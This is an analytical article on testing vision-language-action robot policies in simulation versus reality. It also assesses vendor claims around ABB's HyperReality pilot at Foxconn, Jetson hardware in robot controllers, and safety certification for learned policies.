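A vision model can have high overall accuracy and still make the errors that matter. If one bracket in 100 lies upside down, a model that labels every bracket right way up is 99% accurate but gets every upside-down bracket wrong. The tester should therefore report results for rare cases separately.

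### When correlation misleads

Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated attempts but only 60%, 50% and 40% of real ones. The correlation between simulated and real success rates is 1, even though the simulation overstates every rate by 30 percentage points. A factory could use this simulation to choose the best policy, but if it promised a customer 90% success, the real robots would achieve only 60%.

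*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, which covers the testing of surgical robot policies in simulation, includes a measure that exposes this problem. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) defines mean bias error as the average of simulated minus real success:

MBE = (1/N) × Σ (Sᵢ − Rᵢ)

Here Sᵢ and Rᵢ are the simulated and real success rates of policy i, and N is the number of pairs. The formula gives +30 points for the three policies above. Because positive and negative errors can cancel, a tester should also report the average absolute error.

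Mixing easy and hard tasks can also produce a high correlation. For example, policies A and B might succeed 90% and 85% of the time on an easy real task, but 85% and 90% in simulation. On a hard task, they might succeed 20% and 15% of the time in reality, but 15% and 20% in simulation. The correlation across all four pairs is 0.99 because the easy task has much higher success rates in both settings, yet the simulator ranks the worse policy higher on both tasks.

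*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the correlation between simulated and real results becomes unstable when all the policies are about equally good, because small random differences then decide the outcome. A low correlation among three similar policies therefore does not prove that the simulator is bad.

Rank measures address the choice between policies directly. Spearman correlation compares the two rankings instead of the scores:

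ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ dᵢ² / (N × (N² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between policy i's simulated and real ranks. Suppose the real rates are still 60%, 50% and 40%, but the simulator gives 80%, 90% and 70%. The top two policies have swapped ranks, so ρ falls to 0.5.

The factory loses 10 points of real success because of that swap. If the top two policies had differed by only 1 point, ρ would be the same but the mistake would hardly matter. Mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) uses, accounts for the size of the gap. For each policy, the tester finds the other policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it and takes the largest gap in real success. The tester then averages these gaps over all the policies. In this example the gaps are 10, 10 and 0 points, which average 6.7. If the simulator had ranked the worst policy first and kept the other two in order, the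 average would be 16.7. *H2RBench* (2026) reports correlation over 16 combinations of method and task, and adds this measure to check the order of the methods within each task.

### How many trials a claim needs

A robot that succeeds in 99 of 100 trials may have a true success rate below 99%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 94.6% to almost 100%. At the lower end, the robot would fail about 5.4% of the time, more than five times the 1% failure rate seen in the trials.

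To demonstrate a success rate of at least 99%, the tester has to show that a less reliable robot would be unlikely to pass the same test by luck. A robot with a true success rate of exactly 99% completes n independent trials without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 trials without a failure demonstrate a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence.

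A test that allows one failure needs 473 trials. The tester has to choose between the two tests beforehand, because continuing after a failure gives a poor robot a second chance to pass. Even a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time has only about a 74% chance of passing the shorter test, which requires 299 trials without a failure.

The more steps a job has, the more reliable each step must be. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), assuming that failures are independent and the robot cannot recover from them. For the job to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time, and demonstrating that would take roughly 6,000 trials of each step without a failure. Running the whole job 299 times without a failure would demonstrate the same 99% success rate. This requires much less testing and also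 catches faults that one step passes on to the next.

Measuring the gap between simulation and reality takes many real trials. If the real robot succeeds about 90% of the time, 100 trials measure that rate only to within about 6 percentage points either way. A simulation that predicted 95% might be right or might be 10 points too optimistic. With 1,000 real trials, the margin shrinks to about 2 points.

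These calculations don't help if the trials are too alike. Picking the same clean bracket 299 times under the same lamp shows reliability only for that bracket and that lamp.

### How well simulation has predicted real success

Two earlier projects compared simulation with real robots from opposite directions. In IndustReal (2023), Nvidia researchers and colleagues trained policies in simulation to insert pegs and assemble gears, then ran them on a real arm. SIMPLER (2024) tested policies trained on real data in simulation, to see whether the results would rank them in the same order as tests on real robots.

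Several later papers follow SIMPLER's approach. Simulation has generally been better at comparing policies than at predicting exact success rates. *DREAM* (2026) tested three types of policy on two tasks, both on a robot and in a simulated reconstruction with the same object positions and success criteria. Simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real ones in all but one case, a policy with a low success rate at packing fruit, where the two matched. The comparison between policies still held, but a company that relied on the simulated rates might have rejected a policy that was good enough.

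*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) covers tasks with soft objects, such as packing toys and routing a rope. For one toy-packing policy, simulated and real success both peaked after 5,000 training steps and had dropped well below that peak by 7,000. An engineer could have used the simulation to choose the best version before testing on the robot. In other cases the trends matched but the success rates did not, partly because each version had only 16 to 27 test attempts. With 20 attempts, a policy that succeeds half the time can easily score anywhere from 30% to 70%.

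*WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success across three tasks and four types of policy, with simulated success close to real success. That closeness matters more than the correlation, which combines tasks and levels of difficulty and so could be high for the reason described above.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the smallest error. Its system, HF-WM, predicted real success rates to within 2.41 percentage points on average over 90 matched sessions. The sessions covered several policies, and in a group of 30, one extra success changes the rate by 3.3 points. The close agreement is encouraging, but repeating the experiment could easily produce a larger error.

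Even a correct success rate may apply only to the conditions of the test. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated tests of two vision-language-action models, X-VLA and π0.5. Each succeeded about 98% of the time on a standard set of picking tasks, but in six of the ten tasks, the object to pick up started in the same place in every test. The researchers moved the object by 4 to 12 cm and kept only the placements where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time, which showed the task was still possible. X-VLA's success rate fell to 22.1%, and π0.5's fell to 89.5%.

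Further training sometimes made a model more fragile without affecting its standard score. On one task, π0.5 succeeded every time from the standard positions before and after the extra training, but its success rate at the moved positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. A factory could easily miss such a loss if it adapts a model to its own demonstrations and then tests it with the tray where the demonstrators put it.

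Settings outside the model also affected success. By default, π0.5 carries out 50 predicted actions, or 2.5 seconds of movement, before it uses a new camera image. When the team cut this to ten actions, success at the moved positions rose from 40.2% to 89.5%. The same change made almost no difference to X-VLA. For another model, adding two irrelevant words to the instruction lowered success by 76 points. A supplier that quotes a success rate should also state these settings, and the factory should use the same ones.

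At the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026, Nvidia introduced GR00T 2, a model that predicts how its actions will change the scene. Docca reports an average success rate of 71% across 50 tasks after one demonstration per task, and 95% after five. With no demonstrations of the specific tasks, the model completed 40 of the 50 "at least once". That is a lenient standard, since a robot that succeeds in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten. Docca doesn't give the number of attempts or say whether the robots were real or simulated. The results are better evidence that GR00T 2 learns quickly than that its simulated results hold in a factory.

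One project from the same announcement is closer to assembly work. The company MicroAGI trains GR00T 2 in Isaac Lab and Newton to swap Ethernet cables with a robot arm, and its software automates much of the work of building and calibrating the simulation. Docca gives no success rate for the cable swaps.

### A test for the factory's own cell

A factory can measure the gap for itself, and the result will be more useful than any supplier's average. For the cell that fits brackets into housings, a reasonable test would go like this:

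1. Define success before the first trial. For example, the bracket must sit fully in the housing within ten seconds, undamaged, with no human help.
2. Freeze the model, the robot program, the calibration and the camera settings. Also freeze the wording of any instruction and the number of actions between camera images. If anyone changes one of these, start the count again.
3. Hold out parts and lighting. The test should include production batches and lighting conditions that supplied no training images and played no part in choosing the model.
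4. Draw up a random list of bracket positions and run it in simulation. Save the results before starting the real trials, so that nobody can adjust the simulated friction or lamps until the two agree.
5. Run the same list on the real robot. Film every trial and log every human intervention, with its time, length and reason.
6. Count a trial with an intervention as a failure, even if the robot then finishes the job.

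Testing every combination of three batches, four kinds of light and 25 positions takes 300 trials, one more than the zero-failure test requires. At 30 seconds each, including the reset, the trials take two and a half hours of robot time, though the team may have to wait for the right daylight.

Suppose the robot succeeds in 294 of the 300 trials, or 98%, and all six failures happen in evening light. It then succeeds in only 69 of the 75 evening-light trials, or 92%, so the line would have a problem every evening that the overall rate doesn't show. If the simulation predicted the evening failures, the engineer can test remedies there. If it predicted none, the first thing to check is the simulated light and reflections.

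The log of interventions matters because staff often correct a robot without thinking. If a robot completes 99 of 100 trials but an operator straightened the tray in seven of those 99, its unaided success rate is 92%.

If the team retrains the model on images of the failures, as ABB Robotics and Nvidia recommend, those images can no longer serve as an independent test. The team then needs to repeat the old trials and also test the new version on a new batch of brackets and a new list of positions.

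## Judging Foxconn's electronics assembly pilot

A company that has not built a robot cell cannot run that test, so it has to judge HyperReality by other companies' results. The best-known early user is Foxconn, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, which was piloting the software in March 2026.

### The task

ABB Robotics describes the job as assembling "a tiny piece in consumer electronics". The piece has a delicate metal structure, so the robot must pick it up, place it and control the assembly movement precisely. The device comes in several variants that need different production methods. According to ABB, the set-up needs fine-tuning and often takes extra debugging time and engineers.

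Foxconn trains the robots on synthetic data in HyperReality, then moves them to the production line. Zhe Shi, Foxconn's chief digital officer, said simulation had not been accurate enough for this kind of work until now. He also expects the tools to allow "parallel engineering", which presumably means designing the product and preparing the production line at the same time.

In March, Foxconn's savings were still a forecast. ABB wrote that Foxconn "will reduce" set-up times and costs, and Nvidia wrote that Foxconn "expects" to do so.

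### Why each variant takes so long to set up

Suppose a device has six variants, and an engineer has to adjust five things for each: the camera, grip, approach path, final position and pressing force. If each adjustment takes 20 attempts of ten minutes each, including inspection, set-up takes 6 × 5 × 20 × 10 minutes, or 100 hours. The line may not be able to make anything else during that time. A later change to a shared part, such as the gripper's fingers, can mean repeating much of the work for all six variants.

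Fine tolerances increase the number of attempts needed to fit a part. A thin metal part can also bend, so a grip firm enough to hold it may deform it. The robot may then put the part in exactly the right place and still fail to fit it.

Synthetic images can replace some of the camera work, since an engineer can render them before the factory has any real parts of a new variant. The pilot may also use simulation to set the grip and the pressing force, but ABB does not say which parts of the task the robots learn virtually.

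Simulation can also help with force. *Simulation-based Learning of Electrical Cabinet Assembly Using Robot Skills* (2026) describes a robot that mounts terminals on the metal rails inside electrical cabinets. The researchers started with ready-made movements that control position and force, trained the robot in simulation to adapt them to typical deviations in the parts and the process, and tested the result on a real robot. Foxconn could use a similar method, but it would also need to model how its delicate part bends.

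ABB says Foxconn will save money by "eliminating physical training and tests". Foxconn could plausibly eliminate the training, at least for the camera, but eliminating the tests would be unwise because the simulated stiffness or friction may be wrong. A more realistic goal is for simulation to produce settings that need 20 real attempts on the line instead of hundreds.

### What is still unpublished

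ABB, Nvidia and Foxconn do not appear to have published any of the following:

- the product, the part's dimensions or its tolerances
- the number of robot cells, or how long they have run
- the number of trials
- the yield, meaning the share of units that come out good
- the cycle time
- the method Foxconn used before, or how it compares the two

The only performance figure is 99 percent, and it is undefined. A buyer therefore cannot tell whether Foxconn is running one cell in a laboratory or 20 on a phone production line.

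ABB has mentioned the pilot since March but has given no new numbers. At the Computex trade show in June, it presented Foxconn as an example of combining synthetic and production data to keep improving automation, AI Spectrum India reported. That suggests Foxconn had begun using data from real production in training, though ABB did not say how much data it used or what improved as a result. No results from the pilot appear to have come out by early December.

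At Computex, ABB also said HyperReality could help factories get closer to 100% overall equipment effectiveness. This standard measure multiplies the share of planned time that a line runs, its speed relative to the ideal, and the share of good units. A line that runs 90% of the time, at 95% of its ideal speed, with 99% good units, scores about 85%. Most of the loss here comes from stoppages, which include changeovers between variants. Foxconn could therefore show much of the pilot's value by publishing this score from before and after the pilot.

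### Foxconn's other projects with Nvidia

Foxconn has several other robot projects that involve Nvidia, and it would be easy to mistake their results for the pilot's.

Foxconn's work with Skild AI is the most likely source of confusion, because Skild also has a partnership with ABB. Skild AI's *The Reindustrial Revolution* (2026) describes a task for two robot arms on the production lines for Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia's AI processors. The arms place a busbar, a metal bar that carries power, and then a block that limits its movement. They drive 16 screws and then remove the block. People did this job at the time. Skild fine-tunes its general robot model for the task with a small amount of robot data, which may come from simulation.

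Accounts differ on how far the pilot has progressed. In March, Reuters' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* (2026) reported that the companies called it an early commercial deployment, while Skild wrote that it "will ship" the software. The Next Web's *The “GPT moment” for robots is already here* (2026), which draws on an interview with Skild's co-founder, reported that the software was running on assembly lines in Houston by August. A month later, Nvidia wrote that the companies "are deploying" it. None of these accounts gives a yield or cycle time for the line.

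In September Skild also introduced S1, a model that attempts a new task after watching one video of it. *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* (Crow, 2026) reports that Skild had tested S1 at Nvidia's Houston factory and planned to deploy it by 2027. Nvidia says S1 succeeded at about 66% of steps in Skild's tests on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 9% for a similar system. That is a big advance in learning from one example, but the success rate is still much too low for a production line. The result is also weak evidence about the Blackwell work, where Skild trains the model for the specific job.

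A project that Foxconn and Nvidia reported in October 2026 is far better documented. Their robots assemble test trays for the GB300 NVL72, a rack-sized AI computer. Nvidia uses the trays to check its systems before shipping them. Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026) uses Foxconn's formal name, Hon Hai, and reports that robots had improved the success rates of critical steps. The Russian site ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* (2026) gives the figures from Nvidia's own account:

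| Step | Success rate | Time | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a busbar with 16 screws | Over 95% | 160 seconds | 99.5% in 124 seconds |
| Plugging in four cables | 90–95% | About 40 seconds per cable | At most 72 seconds for all four |

At a 95% success rate, the robot fails on one busbar in 20, ten times the target failure rate. If it plugs in the four cables one after another at 40 seconds each, it takes 160 seconds, more than twice the time allowed. If the 90–95% success rate applies to each cable, the robot plugs in all four without a failure 66–81% of the time. Nvidia acknowledges that the system is not ready for mass use, partly because the two arms still have trouble coordinating.

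These results fall short of the targets, but they are more useful to a buyer than the ABB pilot's because they show what the robots did, how long it took and how much they still have to improve. They also show that Foxconn and Nvidia can publish such figures when they choose to.

The virtual factory in Guadalajara, Mexico, is an older project. *Foxconn Trains Robots, Streamlines Assembly With NVIDIA AI and Omniverse*, by Nvidia's Madison Huang, describes how Foxconn modelled a new plant for Blackwell servers with Omniverse and software from Siemens, the German engineering company. Engineers used the model to position robot arms and sensors before the plant opened. Foxconn expected the plant to use over 30% less electricity a year, but that forecast covers the whole factory and doesn't show how well a robot places a small metal part.

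Foxconn also uses an AI camera system from DeepHow to check that assembly follows the correct procedure. In June 2026 Nvidia reported that the system raised first-pass yield, the share of units that pass inspection without rework, by 3%. It did not give the starting yield. If that was 90%, for example, the new yield would be 93% if Nvidia means percentage points, or 92.7% if it means a relative increase.

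Foxconn's humanoid robots are a separate matter. *Foxconn's Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says* (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026) reports a plan to put "fewer than 10" on a Houston server line in April. By November, Foxconn was looking beyond humanoids and promoting industrial and medical robots at its annual technology day, according to *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype* (Liao, 2026).

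### The claimed savings of 80, 40 and 50 percent

ABB Robotics claims that HyperReality cuts set-up and commissioning time by up to 80% and costs by up to 40%, and speeds up time to market by 50%. It attributes the figures to its own analysis but gives no baselines and does not say whether they come from real projects or a calculation.

The 80% reduction applies only to commissioning, so its effect on the whole project depends on how much of the project is commissioning. If commissioning takes 10 weeks of a 40-week project, an 80% cut saves 8 weeks, or 20% of the total. Even eliminating commissioning would shorten the project by only 25%.

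Cutting set-up and commissioning time by 80% would halve a project's length on its own only if those stages took up 62.5% of the project, or 25 weeks out of 40. If they take up less, the 50% claim requires large savings elsewhere. Parallel engineering might provide some of them, if Foxconn can prepare a line while the product's design is still changing. But Foxconn would then have to redo some of that preparation after a late design change.

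The 50% claim is also loosely worded. "Accelerating" by 50% could mean halving the time, which would cut 40 weeks to 20, or working one and a half times as fast, which would cut them to almost 27. In March ABB stated the figure without a qualifier, while Nvidia wrote "as much as 50%". By June, AI Spectrum India was reporting ABB's estimate as "up to 50 per cent".

ABB attributes the 40% cost saving to eliminating physical prototypes, while Nvidia calls it a cut in deployment costs. If a robot cell costs $500,000, including $50,000 for prototypes, eliminating the prototypes saves 10%. To save 40% this way, the prototypes would have to cost $200,000. Faster commissioning would save some money too, but the factory still has to buy the robots, grippers and safety equipment.

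The missing baseline matters most to existing RobotStudio customers. If programming a cell takes 10 weeks by hand, 5 with ordinary RobotStudio and 2 with HyperReality, then HyperReality saves 80% compared with programming by hand, but only 60% compared with the software these customers already have. A customer should ask ABB which comparison it made and how many weeks the percentage represents.

### Workr and small manufacturers

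Foxconn can spread the work of preparing a simulation over very large production runs. If an engineer spends 40 hours preparing one variant, that adds about 0.14 seconds of work per unit over a million units, but nearly five minutes per unit for a workshop making 500. A good result at Foxconn would therefore not show that the method is worthwhile for a small manufacturer.

Workr, the other early user that ABB and Nvidia named, is trying to solve this problem. It combines ABB robots with its own AI platform, WorkrCore, and trains them on synthetic data made with the Omniverse libraries. Small manufacturers get robots that are already trained, and their operators do not need to know programming.

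Before GTC, ABB and Nvidia said Workr would demonstrate its robots there. The main attraction was speed, which the companies described in three different ways. ABB wrote that the robots learn new tasks in minutes. Nvidia wrote in a companion post that they take on new parts in minutes, and in its conference announcement that manufacturers can deploy them in minutes. Recognising a new part is much easier than learning a new task, and deployment normally includes installing the robot, building fixtures and checking safety.

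Neither ABB nor Nvidia appears to have reported which parts the robots handled in the demonstration, how long a new part took or how often the robots failed. A small manufacturer can test the system by bringing Workr a part it has never handled and measuring the time from the part's arrival until the robot has made 100 good units, including any remote work by Workr's engineers.

### Records to ask for

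A buyer considering HyperReality should ask a customer with similar products for four records and keep the same records during its own pilot.

| Record | How to count it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass yield | Units that pass inspection with no rework or second attempt, divided by all units started | Rework that the final yield hides |
| Engineer hours per variant | All hours from the design file to approved production, including the supplier's, with each variant listed separately | Whether later variants really take less work |
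| Changeover time | Time from the last good unit of one variant to the first good unit of the next at full speed | Gripper swaps and camera adjustments that still happen on the line |
| Simulation cost | Licences, computers, modelling, measuring real parts, and updates after every design change | Work that has only moved from the factory floor to an office |

If 950 of 1,000 units pass the first time and 40 more pass after rework, the first-pass yield is 95% and the final yield is 99%. A supplier could honestly quote either number, so the buyer should ask for both.

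*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) is a good model for such records. It describes a robot that used learned skills to insert and solder cables on a working electric-motor line at a Neuromeka factory in Pohang, South Korea. The researchers compared the robot's cycle time with 37 measurements from three experienced workers. They also reported total output and the share of finished motors that passed quality control, and had people compare robot and human solder joints without knowing which were which.

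The researchers also separated the robot's nominal cycle time from its actual pace on the line, which included pauses for safety and material handling. A buyer should insist on the actual pace, because it determines how many units the factory can ship. One of the main causes of failure was motor configurations missing from the robot's original training data, for which the team had to add corrections. Foxconn could have the same trouble with a product that has many variants, so its records should show how the robot performs on each new variant before retraining.

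Whether the simulation saves engineers time overall depends on the hours needed to build and maintain it as well as the hours it saves on each variant. Suppose it takes 300 hours to build and 120 hours a year to maintain, and cuts the work on each variant from 80 hours to 20. With four new variants a year, the factory saves 240 hours, or 120 after maintenance, and needs two and a half years to recover the 300 hours, by which time the product may be off the market. With eight variants a year, it needs ten months.

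## Running AI models beside the robot controller

Once a model has passed its tests, it needs a computer on the factory floor that can run it fast enough for the robot to use its output. Nvidia said in its March announcement that all four robot makers were building Jetson modules into their controllers to do this, but some of the makers' own statements and products do not match this.

### Dividing the work between model and controller

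A vision-language-action model might output the arm's next position ten times a second, but the motors need new commands far more often. A controller running at 250 Hz sends one every 4 ms, so it has to fill in 25 steps for each position the model outputs.

Suppose the model is moving the arm at 1 m/s, with each new target 100 mm beyond the last. The controller calculates 25 positions, 4 mm apart, to reach each target. If it passed the target straight to the motors, the arm would have to cover 100 mm in 4 ms, a speed of 25 m/s. The controller also has to round off changes of direction. Turning from 1 m/s forwards to 1 m/s sideways in a single step would take an acceleration of about 354 m/s², or 36 times gravity. Spreading the turn over 100 ms reduces that to about 14 m/s².

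The safety functions run separately from the model and the ordinary motion software. They compare the joints' measured positions and speeds with fixed limits, and stop the motors if the arm exceeds one. They need no information about the task the model was carrying out.

### How delay becomes a position error

An arm moving at 1 m/s travels 100 mm during a 100 ms delay between the camera image and the resulting command. If the image has an exact timestamp, the controller can correct for this movement using the arm's position at that time.

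Moving parts are harder. A conveyor running at 0.2 m/s carries a part 20 mm during a 100 ms delay. If a sensor measures the belt's speed to within 5%, the controller can correct for all but 1 mm of that movement. But if the delay varies by 20 ms either way and the images have no time stamp, the error can reach 4 mm. A steady delay is therefore easier to correct for than a shorter one that varies, which is a good reason to run the model at the machine instead of sending images to a data centre.

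Inbolt, a French company, makes software that finds parts with a 3D camera. FANUC America lists a detection time of 100 ms for Inbolt's system on a CRX arm, where the software can also stream corrected joint commands as a part moves along a line. Inbolt quotes less than 80 ms with the AI Accelerator, Universal Robots' add-on computer. Both figures cover only detection, so the robot's full response takes longer.

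Planning movements in batches adds a much longer delay. The π0.5 model uses 2.5-second batches by default, so an arm moving at 1 m/s could travel 2.5 m before the model uses a new image. Saving 50 ms with a faster computer would make almost no difference unless the engineer also shortened the batches. Shorter batches do need a fast computer, because the model has to finish planning the next batch before the arm finishes the current one.

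### ABB, FANUC and KUKA

On 9 March, ABB Robotics wrote that it was "assessing the potential" to integrate Jetson into its OmniCore controller. In a companion post, Nvidia wrote that ABB was "exploring" the idea. A week later, Nvidia listed ABB among four companies that "are integrating" Jetson modules into their controllers. Nvidia probably used one verb for four companies at different stages.

DataCenterNews US reported that ABB and Nvidia had set no timetable or scope for the work, and ABB does not appear to have announced a decision since. ABB already uses Jetson in mobile robots that navigate by camera, but that does not mean its fixed-arm controllers include one. Someone buying an OmniCore arm now should budget for a separate computer if the job needs a large AI model.

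At the Tokyo exhibition in December 2025, FANUC demonstrated a robot that uses a Jetson AGX Orin module to move out of people's way. For its own exhibition in May 2026, it replaced that module with a Jetson T5000, from the newer Thor generation. FANUC does not say whether the module sits inside the robot's controller or beside it, or when customers will be able to buy the system.

Nvidia once announced that FANUC would adopt Jetson AGX Xavier, which is two generations older than Thor. A buyer should therefore treat a robot maker's Jetson announcement as a sign of interest and wait for a part number before planning around it.

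In March, the claim about KUKA's controllers rested on Nvidia's word alone.

### Is Jetson Thor 7.5 times as fast?

FANUC says the new module improved its robot's AI compute "by more than 7.5 times". The figure matches Nvidia's headline specifications of 275 trillion operations per second for the 64 GB AGX Orin and 2,070 trillion for the T5000, a ratio of about 7.53.

However, Orin's rating is for 8-bit whole numbers, while Thor's is for 4-bit floating-point numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, Thor's rating falls to about 1,035 trillion, or 3.8 times Orin's. A model gets the full benefit only if it still works well after engineers convert it to 4 bits. All these ratings also assume that the model contains zeros in a pattern that lets the chip skip many calculations.

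Memory speed can limit a model more than arithmetic speed. Thor reads data from memory at 273 GB per second, only a third faster than Orin, which reads 205 GB per second. A model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 3 GB at 8 bits, so reading it once takes about 15 ms on Orin and 11 ms on Thor. Converting it to 4 bits cuts Thor's time to 5.5 ms, which is less than three times as fast as Orin at 8 bits.

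Running the model also accounts for only part of a robot's reaction time. Suppose a robot takes 100 ms to react: 30 ms to capture and transfer the image, 40 ms to run the model, 10 ms to plan the motion and 20 ms for the arm to start following the new path. If the model runs 7.5 times as fast, its time falls from 40 ms to about 5 ms and the total falls to about 65 ms, so the robot reacts only about 1.5 times as fast.

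FANUC says its robot now avoids people "more quickly and smoothly" but gives no response time. A buyer should ask how long the arm takes to react when a person moves, measured with the same model on both modules. The T5000 can draw up to 130 W, about twice as much as AGX Orin, so an engineer fitting one in a sealed cabinet needs to check the cooling.

### Yaskawa's MOTOMAN NEXT

Yaskawa already had a Jetson-based product, the MOTOMAN NEXT series, when Nvidia made its announcement. It launched the series in November 2023 for jobs that still depend on a worker's judgement, such as handling items of varying shape, and planned to start selling the first five models that December (Yaskawa, 2023). It launched seven models in North America in September 2024, with payloads from 4 to 35 kg, according to *Yaskawa Announces Next-Generation Motoman NEXT Platform to Redefine Adaptive Robotic Automation*.

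The product's robot control unit moves the arm, while a separate autonomous control unit runs the AI on a Jetson Orin NX, a smaller module than the AGX Orin in FANUC's first demonstration. The trade article *MOTOMAN NEXT* explains that the autonomous control unit runs Linux and accepts software in Docker containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs. An integrator can therefore replace a vision model without rewriting the software that drives the motors.

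To pick from a bin of mixed parts, the vision software locates an item, then a path planner looks for a route that avoids collisions. According to Yaskawa Motoman, Yaskawa's American business, a service called Robot Control passes the result to the part of the system that moves the robot. Customers can run Yaskawa's own AI software or other companies' models, and in July 2026 Yaskawa announced a version that uses Google's Gemini Robotics.

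It is less clear whether every buyer gets the Jetson. Yaskawa Motoman's *Motoman NEXT* describes the autonomous control unit as built in. The company's page for the controller, *YNX1000*, first says that the controller includes the unit, then lists the unit as an "add-on option". Buyers may want to check that it appears on the quotation.

Sales are also hard to judge. In Yaskawa's *Q&A for "MOTOMAN NEXT Series" Briefing (Summary)* (2023), the head of the robotics division said that the robots would cost more than ordinary ones and that early sales might grow only moderately. He said Yaskawa would measure success by the number of installations in areas nobody had automated before. The company does not appear to have published that number. In July 2026, Yaskawa's *FY2026 1Q Financial Results* (2026) listed AI robots among its core products but gave no unit sales.

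One known user is Yaskawa itself. Its Robot Plant No. 5 in Kitakyushu, which began full operation in July 2026, uses AI robots for work that previously depended on people (Yaskawa, 2026). This is real production, but Yaskawa's own engineers are on hand to fix problems, so the plant is weaker evidence of how well the robots would work for an ordinary customer.

MOTOMAN NEXT is also a separate range, and Yaskawa Motoman still recommends traditional controllers for high-speed industrial work. A factory with ordinary Yaskawa robots may therefore not be able to add the same unit to them.

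### Universal Robots' Gen 7 and Inbolt

Universal Robots first offered AI on a separate computer. According to the company, its AI Accelerator kit contains a camera and an Advantech computing module based on Jetson Orin. Software from Inbolt and other companies ran on it.

On 14 September 2026, Universal Robots announced its Gen 7 platform, with three new arms and a controller called CB7 Core (*ユニバーサルロボット、フィジカルAI対応の第7世代協働ロボットプラットフォーム「Gen 7」を発表*, 2026). The controller has 40% more computing power than the previous generation, takes up 30% less space, and works with the company's older e-Series and UR Series arms. The new arms carry data, power and safety signals to the wrist, so engineers can connect a camera there without running cables along the arm.

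Inbolt's vision software now runs on the CB7 Core without a separate industrial PC, as Wessling (2026) reported in *Inbolt 3D vision runs on Universal Robots' Gen 7 controller* on 4 December. On every cycle, the software locates the part and shifts the robot's taught path to match. If an engine block arrives 10 mm to the left, the screwdriver's path shifts left by the same amount. This is a much smaller task than generating every movement with a vision-language-action model.

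Neither Wessling nor Universal Robots names the maker of the CB7 Core's processor, and Universal Robots' *Controllers* doesn't either. One hint is that the previous generation used an Intel Atom, a low-power general-purpose processor, according to Automation Distribution's *Universal Robots Controller Box OEM DC, CB5.6 (PolyScope X)*. The CB7 Core probably doesn't have a Jetson, since Universal Robots advertised the one in its AI Accelerator.

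Some useful AI can therefore run on a robot controller with no announced Nvidia hardware. Universal Robots still supports external computers for larger models. Inbolt's figure of less than 80 ms comes from the Jetson-based set-up, so a buyer would need to ask how long detection takes on the CB7 Core. An extra 200 ms would lengthen the cycle only slightly if the part is stationary, but it could make the cheaper set-up unsuitable for a moving conveyor.

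### What a learned policy changes in safety approval

Universal Robots says the Gen 7 safety functions meet Performance Level d, Category 3. Performance Level d allows a safety function at most one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Category 3 requires that a single fault not disable the function.

Testing alone could not show that a learned policy has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3 million hours without a failure. That is more than 340 years for one robot, or about four months of nonstop running for 1,000 robots.

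Engineers work around this by keeping the policy out of the safety functions. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, supports this approach. Its 2025 revision, the first since 2011, gives more detailed requirements for safety functions, incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share space with people, and adds cybersecurity requirements. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole application, including the gripper, the workpieces and the task. The German inspection company TÜV has certified the Gen 7 arms to Part 1, but that certification does not cover a cell in which the arm carries a sharp metal sheet.

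A learned policy mainly changes the risk assessment for the whole cell. An assessor can examine every path the arm will follow under a taught program, but a learned policy may respond to an unusual image with a movement nobody has seen before. The assessor should therefore assume that the arm can go anywhere its limits allow, at the highest permitted speed. The cell may need a larger fence or a lower speed limit than it would with a taught program.

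The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, makes it more important to keep AI separate from safety functions. It requires an outside body to assess safety components and built-in safety systems whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A policy that picks brackets is not a safety function and should not trigger this requirement if separate safety functions protect people. A learned model that detects people and decides when to stop the arm may well trigger it. It is less clear how the rule applies to a model that stops learning before the machine goes on sale, so the manufacturer should settle this with the assessment body early.

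A factory that updates a robot's software can also take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the manufacturer did not plan for the change and the change creates a new hazard that needs extra protection. This could happen if the factory retrains a model so that the robot swings heavier parts over a walkway, but it is unlikely if the model is only retrained to recognise a new bracket.

Nvidia's contribution is Halos, a collection of safety hardware, software and services that it extended from cars to robots in June 2025. In *European Robot Makers Adopt NVIDIA Isaac, Omniverse and Halos*, Nvidia's Madison Huang describes an inspection lab accredited by an American standards body. The lab checks products against Nvidia's own safety and cybersecurity requirements. Its first robotics members included Boston Dynamics and the forklift maker KION, but none of the four robot makers in the March announcement.

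Halos can give a component maker useful evidence, but it does not replace the assessment of a finished cell. The safety software Huang describes is for IGX, a different Nvidia computer family from Jetson, so a Jetson in a controller does not automatically come with it. Halos also includes an AI agent that monitors robots from outside. A factory could use it to spot risky behaviour, but if the factory relied on it to stop the robot, the agent would become part of the safety system and need approval as such.

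### Setting limits that the model cannot change

A safe design puts two sets of limits between the model and the motors. For example, if the risk assessment allows the arm to move at up to 500 mm/s, the engineer sets that as the certified limit and 400 mm/s as the limit in the ordinary software. If the model commands 1,000 mm/s, the ordinary software slows the movement to 400 mm/s and the robot keeps working. If that software fails and the arm exceeds 500 mm/s, the safety function stops it.

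The model's computer should not be able to change the certified limits or restart the robot after a safety stop. A person should do both, and the controller should record any change.

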